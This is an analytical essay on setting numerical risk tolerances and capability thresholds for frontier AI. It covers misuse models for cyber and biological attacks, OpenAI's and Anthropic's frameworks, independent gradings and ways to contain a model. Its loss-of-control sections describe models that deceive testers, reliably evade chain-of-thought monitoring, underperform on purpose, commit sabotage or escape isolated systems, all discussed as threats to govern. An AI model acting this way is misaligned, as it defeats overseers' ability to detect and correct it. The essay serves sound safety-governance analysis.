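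The experts have to assume success at the earlier steps because the chances of success at each step are related. A group that can plan an attack well is probably also better than average at producing a pathogen, so multiplying the average success rates for all groups would make the attack look less likely than it is. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

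### Finding the two thresholds

The developer can now work out how capable a model may be before it needs safeguards. Dividing 0.1 percentage points among twenty groups leaves 0.005 points for each. A model therefore needs no safeguards if it raises a group's chance of success from 0.01% to no more than 0.015%. This limit is low enough that a model would reach it just by raising the chance of success at planning from 20% to 30%.

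Above that level, safeguards must stop some groups from gaining the model's help. For chances this small, a simple formula is accurate enough:

added risk = number of groups × (chance with the model − chance without it) × share of groups that get past the safeguards

For the model in the table, the first two terms come to 20 × 0.09, or 1.8 percentage points. To bring this down to 0.1 points, the developer can let through only about 6% of the groups (0.1 ÷ 1.8), so its safeguards must stop about 94%. If the model raised each group's chance only to 0.03%, the added risk without safeguards would be 0.4 points, and stopping 75% of the groups would be enough.

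Nobody can observe a group's chance of success or the share of groups that a safeguard stops, so the developer needs substitutes that it can measure. Campos and colleagues use key risk indicators, which are signs of how much risk a model poses, such as its score on a test, and key control indicators, which are signs of how well a safeguard works. The developer sets thresholds for them in pairs, so that if the model reaches a certain score, the safeguards must reach a certain level.

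Fixing any two of the three values, the tolerance and the two thresholds, determines the third. Suppose the best safeguards the developer can build stop 80% of groups. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, it can release a model that raises a group's chance of success to 0.035%, but nothing more capable. Campos and colleagues expect safeguards to limit developers in this way often, because few exist for the most serious risks. They say that if a model is too capable for the available safeguards, the developer must pause development until it has better ones.

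They illustrate the relation with a fictional rule for cyberattacks. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. In a footnote, they admit that linking capabilities to risks in this way is hard with current methods.

### Choosing what to measure

The score that triggers safeguards should correspond to a known amount of risk. Campos and colleagues suggest finding that score with a Delphi survey, in which experts make separate estimates, see what the others think and then estimate again. For example, experts could say which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points. A developer would learn more from a test built from such tasks than from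 an ordinary benchmark, because the scores would correspond to real-world risk.

A low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do. Collman and colleagues point out that tests give a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and criticise developers for treating the result as an upper bound. Campos and colleagues want testers to work as hard as a real attacker would, and to repeat the tests during training and after release, since new tools and techniques can make a finished model more capable. They also want developers to watch for signs of risk outside the company, such as criminals using language models more.

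Control indicators can mislead as well. A filter that stops 94% of dangerous requests will not necessarily stop 94% of groups, because a group can keep trying. A group that tries fifty times, with a 6% chance of success each time, has about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. If one answer is enough, the filter would have to stop about 99.9% of requests to keep out 94% of such groups. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but it shows why a developer has to say whether its figure refers to requests or to attackers.

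Campos and colleagues would protect against theft with security levels that outside auditors have checked. They also expect some models eventually to become so capable that tests can no longer show them to be harmless. The developer would then need positive evidence that the model is safe, perhaps from examining its internal workings. In early 2025, they knew of no method that could provide strong evidence of this kind for large language models.

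### How one uncertain input changes the requirement

The table below changes one part of the invented example at a time and leaves the tolerance at 0.1 percentage points.

| Change to the example | Added risk without safeguards, in percentage points | Share of groups that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.8 | 94% |
| 40 groups try each year | 3.6 | 97% |
| 5 groups try each year | 0.45 | 78% |
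| Each group's chance is a tenth as high, with and without the model | 0.18 | 44% |
| The model raises each group's chance only to 0.015% | 0.1 | None |

Going from 94% to 97% halves the share of groups that may get through, and the last few percentage points are likely to be the hardest to achieve. The number of groups matters as much as anything about the model, but a developer without access to government intelligence has almost no way to count them.

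### SaferAI's nine models of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first attempts to build such models with real data. The project, led by SaferAI, covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the expected damage per year in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

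To estimate the chance that each attack would succeed, Murray and colleagues divided it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They based the starting figures on incident data and case studies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely, and a specialist reviewed each risk model. They chose two benchmarks as key risk indicators, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them.

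They then needed to know how attackers' prospects would change if an AI system could solve harder and harder tasks from these two tests. For a model of ransomware attacks on small companies, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and then revised their answers. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and combined them to produce a range of possible totals.

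The process takes experts weeks or months, so Murray and colleagues used it for only one of the nine models. For the other eight, they simulated five experts with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a human specialist checked for implausible answers. In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher when attackers had the best AI systems of late 2025 than when they had none. It was lower in the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the fall. The simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the starting figures, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

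Both human and simulated experts worked on the ransomware model for small companies, so their estimates can be compared directly. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Eight of the models rely on simulated experts, so their totals may be too low.

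Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. A developer would also have trouble comparing the numbers with a tolerance, because the models estimate average damage, while a tolerance like the one in the Cybench rule limits the chance of damage above a certain amount. As with expected deaths, the same average can come from frequent small losses or rare large ones. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities. They left out safeguards because determined attackers could get around them, though they say a later version could include the chance of this. Until then, developers can use the models to help set a capability threshold, but not to determine how well their safeguards need to work.

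### Forecasts of biological risk

Researchers have far fewer past biological attacks to study, so they rely more on judgement. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

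This forecast links test results to a level of risk, as a key risk indicator should. If a regulator would accept only a 0.1 percentage point increase in this risk, safeguards would have to remove 1.1 of the 1.2 points that the median expert expected AI to add, or about 92%. But a forecast of the final risk doesn't show which step of an attack the experts thought AI would make easier. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) instead uses a simple model to convert test results into a change in risk. The model is based on historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events.

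### A laboratory trial as an input

Any such model needs an estimate of how much AI helps a beginner with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-six could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

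Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, and generally got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

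In the invented example, if the figure of 1.4 applied to a whole attack, each group's chance of success would rise from 0.01% to about 0.014%, just below the level at which safeguards become necessary. At the top of the range, it would rise to about 0.026%, and safeguards would have to stop 69% of groups. At the bottom, the model would make attacks less likely to succeed.

A test done on computers would have given a different answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A similar increase of about 3.4 times in the invented example would mean that safeguards had to stop 79% of groups. The laboratory trial is closer to what an attacker would have to do, so it deserves more weight in estimating the production step. The computer tests may be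 more informative about planning.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Developers have since released more capable models. But the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the tasks were separate exercises, so a person who completed them all might still be unable to carry out a real project.

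### Whether the estimates are reliable enough to use

Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds, concede that estimates of AI risk are "still highly unreliable". In late 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues found in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative or limited in their methods. The laboratory trial is a clear improvement, but experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) still thought it hard to measure rigorously how much AI adds to biological capability. They cited uncertain data and the importance of practical skills that are hard to put into words.

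The trial also gave forecasters a rare chance to check their predictions. Experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, had expected 12% of the participants without AI and 27% of those with it to complete the core tasks. The 27% forecast was about five times the actual rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. The forecasts may have converged without becoming more accurate, since everyone was reacting to the same small trial.

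A sceptic can conclude that a developer could justify almost any safeguard by choosing suitable inputs, and the developer has an incentive to choose low ones. In the invented example, plausible changes to a single number moved the requirement from nothing to 97%. An error in the number of groups could affect the requirement more than anything the developer learned from months of testing its model.

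But a developer that refuses to estimate risk still has to decide which abilities call for safeguards and how strong those safeguards should be. Murray and colleagues argue that without an estimate, it can't know how much its safeguards reduce the risk or show that they are sufficient. A numerical estimate also gives outsiders something specific to dispute. Two analysts who disagree about whether safeguards must stop 94% of groups or 78% may agree about the model and differ only on how many groups there are. Collman and colleagues want the numbers published partly to invite such criticism.

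Koessler and colleagues propose that a developer treat risk estimates as one consideration among several when it sets its capability thresholds. It could give the estimates more weight as they became more reliable. This is sensible while the estimates are so unreliable, but it lets the developer disregard an estimate it dislikes. The developer should therefore have to explain in writing why it set a threshold higher than the estimate implied.

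Ranges also help, because some decisions are the same at both ends. Suppose experts think that the model in the invented example would raise a group's chance of success to somewhere between 0.02% and 0.1%. Safeguards would then have to stop between 50% and 94% of groups. The developer can go ahead if its safeguards stop 97% of groups and can't if they stop 40%, whichever estimate is right. If they stop 80%, the decision depends on whether the true chance of success is above 0.035%, which the developer's next test should try to find out.

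The ranges may be too narrow, however. An expert whose estimates are far from the group's average should usually be less sure and give a wider range. Among the nine experts in the ransomware study, the correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some of them hardly adjusted their confidence.

Touzet and colleagues recommend combining risk estimates with fixed requirements that a system must meet whatever its estimated risk. They found both in all five fields they examined: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. Ziosi and colleagues give a typical example of a fixed requirement: "no single failure shall cause loss of life". An engineer can check a machine against this rule by considering the failure of each part in turn, without knowing how often any part fails.

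An AI developer could adopt similar rules for the systems around its model. It could require that no single employee be able to copy the model's weights, or that a dangerous request always be checked by two separate filters. These rules would still be useful if the developer had badly misjudged the number of attackers. Such rules are much harder to set for the model itself, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, not from parts that someone designed. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that engineers could prove safe.

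## What developers have written for each hazard

A developer that followed the method just described would publish a risk tolerance, the level of ability at which a model would exceed that tolerance, and how strong the safeguards must be once a model reaches that level. In their current texts, OpenAI and Anthropic describe abilities at some length and safeguards more briefly. Neither company includes an acceptable probability of harm in its thresholds.

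OpenAI has two documents in force. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains the High and Critical thresholds, though most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, but the company's list of announcements, *Safety*, shows no new version between 7 October and 9 November. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, written for regulators in California and the European Union, sorts models into three tiers for each of three hazards. Its upper two tiers for weapons and cyberattack resemble High and Critical.

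Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached its ninth version in July, the fifth to take effect that year. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

| Hazard | OpenAI's Tier 2 | Anthropic's thresholds | Severity given for this hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
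| Biological and chemical weapons | "Meaningful" help for a novice making a known threat | "Significantly" helping people with basic training to make known weapons; replacing scarce experts in making new ones | Anthropic compares new weapons with COVID-19 |
| Cyberattack | "Substantial" help for small organisations | None in its main policy | None |
| Loss of control | Expert-level work and reliable evasion of detection | Plausible sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe; automated research | None in numbers |
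| Manipulation | No tiers | None in its main policy | None |

OpenAI's general definition of systemic risk, which includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, applies to all four hazards.

### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI puts a model in Tier 1 if it offers little more than a search engine, or gives minor help to experts. Tier 2 begins when the model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could run the equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

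OpenAI's examples for each tier overlap. A Tier 1 model can troubleshoot common failures and give step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, while a Tier 2 model gives detailed information that "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". A tester who watched a model help a novice fix a failed cell culture could justify placing the model in either tier.

OpenAI's sentence therefore allows very different thresholds for safeguards, depending on what counts as "meaningful" help. In the invented example from the last section, a group has a 0.01% chance of carrying out a successful attack without the model. If the developer decides that help becomes meaningful when it triples that chance, a model that raised the chance to 0.029% would need no safeguards, even though the developer's tolerance would require safeguards that stopped almost three-quarters of the groups. If the developer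 instead set the threshold at 1.4 times, it would add safeguards slightly earlier than its tolerance required.

Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons and another for new ones. A model crosses the first if it can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic says it will respond with protections at least as strong as those it calls ASL-3. These include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and controls against theft.

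The threshold for new weapons is more specific. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it lets this team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic compares the team's prospects with what they would be in a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. The weapons it has in mind would have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. This gives a rough severity, but Anthropic doesn't say how likely such an attack would have to become.

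The safeguards Anthropic plans for itself and those it recommends for the whole industry differ most for new weapons. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on how to detect the most worrying threats early. For the industry, it recommends a strong argument that attackers "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. It thinks this would probably require security close to SL4, the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic doesn't promise that level of security in its own plan for this threshold.

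Anthropic also revised this threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". That could be a sensible correction, but without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether the new wording allows more or less risk.

Developers usually cover chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons in the same policy, but they treat the first two very differently from the last two. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against chemical and biological threats. It argues that building a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. This argument is a good reason to be less concerned about nuclear weapons, as long as governments keep control of the material. It is weaker for a radiological device, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

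### Cyberattack

In Tier 1 of OpenAI's scale for cyberattack, a model gives material technical help with known attack methods. In Tier 2, it removes obstacles that stop small organisations from attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating a whole attack on "reasonably hardened" targets. In Tier 3, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

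Tier 3 is easier to recognise than Tier 2, because a demonstration would either involve a person's help or not, but OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". A company could test a model on ten critical systems, see it break into three, and still argue that three isn't "many".

OpenAI calls these tiers measurable thresholds and says they seek to "quantify model capabilities" and incorporate risk estimates. The published descriptions contain no test score, success rate or probability, though OpenAI may use such figures internally.

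Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for cyberattack, though its safeguards for other thresholds include protection against hackers who might steal a model. The company says it will handle legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints in which Nathan Calvin calls one of these, the compliance framework, weaker than the main policy and says it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

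Because Meta compares each model with others, as described earlier, its threshold depends on the word "uniquely" where OpenAI's depends on "substantial".

### Loss of control

In OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, a Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow situations that testers set up. A Tier 2 model works roughly as well as an expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that monitor its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control.

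These tiers are hard to apply because a model that can evade detection might do so during the test. A biology model that scores badly may simply lack the knowledge, but if testers find no sign that a model can deceive them, it may be harmless or may already have reached Tier 2. OpenAI treats one-time test results as a lower bound on ability, which is appropriate here, but it doesn't explain what evidence would show that a model remained in Tier 1.

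OpenAI describes all of these tiers as exploratory except where they concern AI that improves itself. In 2025, it had already placed long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, the undermining of safeguards, self-replication and adaptation, and nuclear and radiological threats in a research category. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, cybersecurity was then the only category whose thresholds required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model could therefore become better at hiding its aims without reaching any threshold that required such safeguards.

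OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is stricter in one respect, stating that responsible training of frontier models, for now, means giving them no live access to the internet. The company also has its strongest models try to escape from the isolated systems in which it trains others. An auditor could check compliance with the internet rule without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but OpenAI still has to judge whether its combined protections are "sufficient" at each stage.

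Anthropic divides loss of control between two thresholds. Its threshold for misaligned systems covers AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate" ability to pursue goals and conceal what it is doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe. This is close to the language of risk because it refers to a change in probability. But Anthropic doesn't say how large an increase would be substantial, or whether the increase is relative or absolute.

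For this threshold, Anthropic plans to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, how it monitors them, and the overall risk. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its systems won't carry out such sabotage. Developers could support this argument with restrictions on what models can do inside the company, tests of whether models could commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that models don't tend to deceive people.

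Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes severe misalignment of an unknown, pervasive kind as "very unlikely" in its headings, and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". On those words alone, one reader might assume a 5% chance of misalignment and a 40% chance that mitigation fails, which gives a 2% chance of both. Another might assume 0.1% and 20%, which gives 0.02%. Both could reasonably say they agreed with Anthropic, although their estimates differ a hundredfold.

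Anthropic's other threshold, for automated research, has the clearest numbers in its policy. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also applies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

Anthropic counts progress as doubled when a developer makes two years' worth of progress in one year. Suppose a developer normally triples its computing power each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, so its effective resources grow ninefold. Doubled progress would mean growing them 81-fold in one year, which would normally take two. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress, because other limits might hold researchers back.

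Google DeepMind's threshold for the same hazard has no such figure and uses the word "substantially" instead. Anthropic's figure is easier to dispute usefully because people can examine the baseline and the measurements, but it still leaves room for judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But the threshold requires a comparison with the fastest progress over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly to the research, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says it is hard to tell how much AI is speeding up the work. The policy also counts expected progress, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met on the basis of future models. It did so in a 10 November filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging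 Indicators* (2026).

At this threshold, Anthropic thinks any developer should be able to argue that even its own chief executive couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to keep detailed logs of all critical development work, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, and pursue ambitious security research. It says it can't by itself guarantee that such advanced AI is safe. The numerical threshold therefore determines when Anthropic must do more, but doesn't limit how much risk may remain afterwards.

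### Manipulation

OpenAI's first framework had a Critical threshold for persuasion, which a model would reach if its content could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their interests (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying these risks did not meet its criteria for severe harm. It would instead rely on its terms of service, which would restrict political campaigning and lobbying (Fortune, 2025), and on monitoring for violations after release.

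OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 again covers manipulation, which it defines to include election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from the other three hazards, but says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage. It gives no tiers for manipulation, and it expects monitoring of real use to work better than tests before release.

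OpenAI has a reasonable case for monitoring, because a single persuasive message may be harmless and an investigator may recognise an influence operation only after seeing thousands of similar messages from connected accounts. Monitoring is less helpful when the model itself manipulates someone in a private conversation, where there may be no campaign to detect. Monitoring after release also can't inform the decision to release the model.

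Only Google DeepMind and Nvidia listed manipulation in METR's comparison, so most developers had not published even a vague description of how capable of manipulation a model would have to be before they would respond.

### How OpenAI decides that a risk is acceptable

Under OpenAI's governance framework, staff run automated tests before releasing a model and compare the results with scores they chose in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached a new tier. OpenAI treats a high score only as a warning and then looks at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model and more expensive tests by outside organisations. It then makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" about whether the model has reached a threshold.

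OpenAI then considers the scale and probability of the remaining harm, the strength of its safeguards, and a safety margin. If it accepts the risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold.

There is good reason to use judgement, because a model may fail a test due to a software fault or pass because its training data contained the answers. A rule that ignored such evidence would sometimes give the wrong result. The written justification also helps, because a later reviewer could see which assumption failed.

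OpenAI's framework uses general words at every point where a limit would constrain the company. OpenAI has to decide whether help is meaningful, whether safeguards are appropriate and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework doesn't specify which safeguards each tier requires, so someone who knew that a model had reached Tier 2 couldn't work out what share of dangerous requests its filter should stop. Two reviewers could agree on every test result but disagree about whether to approve the model, and both could say they had followed the framework.

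*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's other document, which lists kinds of safeguard but doesn't state how confident the company must be that they work. The post concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". According to Fortune, OpenAI had said before the 2025 revision that it wouldn't release a model with more than a "medium risk". That rule was simpler and, although "medium" is also vague, it at least set a ceiling on a published scale.

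### The reasons developers give for avoiding numbers

Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for the company to give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will make it safe. It therefore asks developers to argue for the safety of their systems when the time comes. It admits that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

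Anthropic's other reason is competition. Its previous policy promised to bring the risks of its own models down to acceptable levels regardless of what others did. The company now argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. This explains why a company might refuse to be bound by a limit, but not why it couldn't publish the level of risk it considers acceptable and then admit to exceeding it.

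OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls full safety cases (structured arguments backed by evidence) an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Last year's model may therefore be a poor guide to next year's, whereas an aircraft engineer can use the failure records of similar parts.

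That is a serious objection to precise estimates. But OpenAI says in its governance framework that it already estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of its four hazards. If those estimates are good enough to inform a decision to release a model, OpenAI could publish them as wide ranges, along with the limit it compared them with. If not, readers need to know how much the estimates influenced the decision.

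OpenAI suggests that developers base shared capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of about 10, and one that gives it 1 in 8 has a perplexity of about 8, so lower is better. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. OpenAI would focus the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the model.

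Perplexity would be a poor substitute for a risk tolerance. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare perplexity scores and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores on internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Any measure of capability would also leave out the safeguards around the model.

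### Independent gradings

SaferAI published the most detailed grading of these texts, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in December 2025. Its researchers graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs this work. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

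Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. SaferAI would have accepted either a number or a qualitative condition.

Developers scored lowest in areas where the science is least settled. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. SaferAI suggests that companies can copy governance methods from older industries but may still have to develop risk analysis methods for AI. It also found that safeguards against loss of control were far less developed than other safeguards, and that companies often described planned research in their place.

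In July 2025, SaferAI gave xAI 57% for defining a tolerance. Five months later, the score had fallen by more than 32 points. It could have fallen because xAI rewrote its policy or because the graders changed their criteria, so finding out whether xAI weakened its standards requires comparing the wording of its policies.

The scores have other limits, several of which SaferAI acknowledges. They are based on what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They measure whether a commitment is present more than how good it is, and they depend on the graders' judgement. SaferAI took its criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the grading. A developer that rejects numerical tolerances on principle will lose marks under these criteria, however well it manages risk.

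The results also predate changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic scored 34% for a policy in which it promised to reduce interim risk "to acceptable levels" when it couldn't put required safeguards in place immediately. It has since replaced that policy with one that separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. OpenAI's governance framework didn't exist when the companies were scored.

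The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also grades companies, using 33 indicators in six areas, and covers many safety practices outside the written frameworks. This broader scope helps readers compare what companies promise with what they do, but SaferAI examines each framework in more detail. A company could rank well on the index for its research or openness without having a usable risk tolerance.

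### Hazards without a limit

The largest gap concerns hazards nobody has identified yet. SaferAI gave most companies scores near zero for commitments to look for unknown risks, because their policies focus on a fixed list of hazards and describe no process for detecting new ones. A developer can't write a capability threshold for an ability nobody has imagined, but it could set a tolerance for deaths from any cause connected with its models and reserve part of that total for causes not yet on its list. Such a limit could use OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths as its severity level.

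The dispute over manipulation is whether a limit makes sense at all. thezvi calls OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion "entirely unpersuasive" and argues that the company remains responsible even if society has to provide much of the response. A defender of OpenAI can point out that a limit in deaths or dollars fits this hazard badly. A campaign that changed the result of an election might kill nobody and damage no property, and its effects would be hard to separate from those of ordinary advertising, journalism and party politics.

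This makes a limit on the final harm impractical for now, but OpenAI could still set a minimum standard for its safeguards. The company already depends on monitoring to find influence operations. It could state the smallest operation its monitoring must detect and how quickly, then have outsiders run harmless test campaigns to check whether it does.

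## Why a threshold fixed in advance gives a definite rule for containment

A developer can try to settle disagreements about a release by setting a limit, and the response to crossing it, before anyone knows how the next model will score. The UK government recommended this in its early guidance and also told companies to be ready to pause development or deployment if the required safeguards were missing.

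The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. A developer can't fit a limit to a result it hasn't seen.
2. If the limit is measurable, people other than the decision-maker can see that a model has crossed it.
3. If the developer has already named its response, its staff have less to argue about when a launch is close.

If all three are true, crossing the limit settles both that the developer must contain the model and how.

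An invented example shows how much it matters when developers set the limit. Suppose they test 1,000 models, of which 100 are too dangerous to release. If the limit is fixed beforehand, 80 of the dangerous models fail, as do 45 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 875 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, or about 2.3%. Suppose instead that each developer looks at its result and then chooses a limit just above it. All 1,000 models pass and 10% of them are dangerous, the same share as before testing, so an outsider learns nothing from a pass about whether a model is safe.

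A measurable limit is useful because the people who decide on a release often want it to go ahead. SaferAI argues in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company with no explicit risk tolerance still has an implicit one, which follows from the safeguards it chooses. It adds that outsiders will find this implicit tolerance hard to examine. With a stated limit, an auditor who has the same test scores as the chief executive should reach the same answer.

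If a company has published a rule for how it will respond to a worrying model, an executive who wants to launch one has to argue for breaking that rule, whereas without it the executive only has to argue that this model is probably fine. Newman, Raman and colleagues regard thresholds as one of very few ways to get a company to refuse a release (*How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, 2025).

The conclusion also requires that the tests produce clear results, that the limit stay in force until they do, and that the company obey it. Events in 2025 and 2026 raised doubts about all three conditions.

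### Ways to contain a model

Containment here means restricting a model's access, use, release or further training so that it can't cause the harm. SaferAI uses the word more narrowly, to mean security against a model being stolen or escaping.

| Response | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More security | Most theft and escape | Customers or staff misuse the model |
| Restricted access | Use of dangerous abilities by strangers | An approved user misuses them |
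| No release | Use by anyone outside the company | The model causes harm from inside, or thieves take it |
| No internal use | Harm through the work that staff give the model | Thieves take the stored weights |
| No further training | Growth in the model's abilities | The existing model does what it could already do |

The right response depends on the hazard. If a developer fears that terrorists will use its model, restricting access and improving security may be enough. A ban on release would do much less to prevent loss of control, because the model could still act from the company's own computers. Stopping training doesn't reduce the risk from a model that is already on sale.

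METR lists promises to halt development among the common elements of companies' policies, but most of these promises are weak. No company scored above 50% for its promise in SaferAI's review, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level, but didn't mention withdrawing models already in use. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system, and only if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

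### When tests can't settle the matter

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections before it knew whether the model needed them. According to Newman and colleagues, the company reported substantially higher risk in parts of acquiring a biological weapon but concluded that the model did not pose major new risks.

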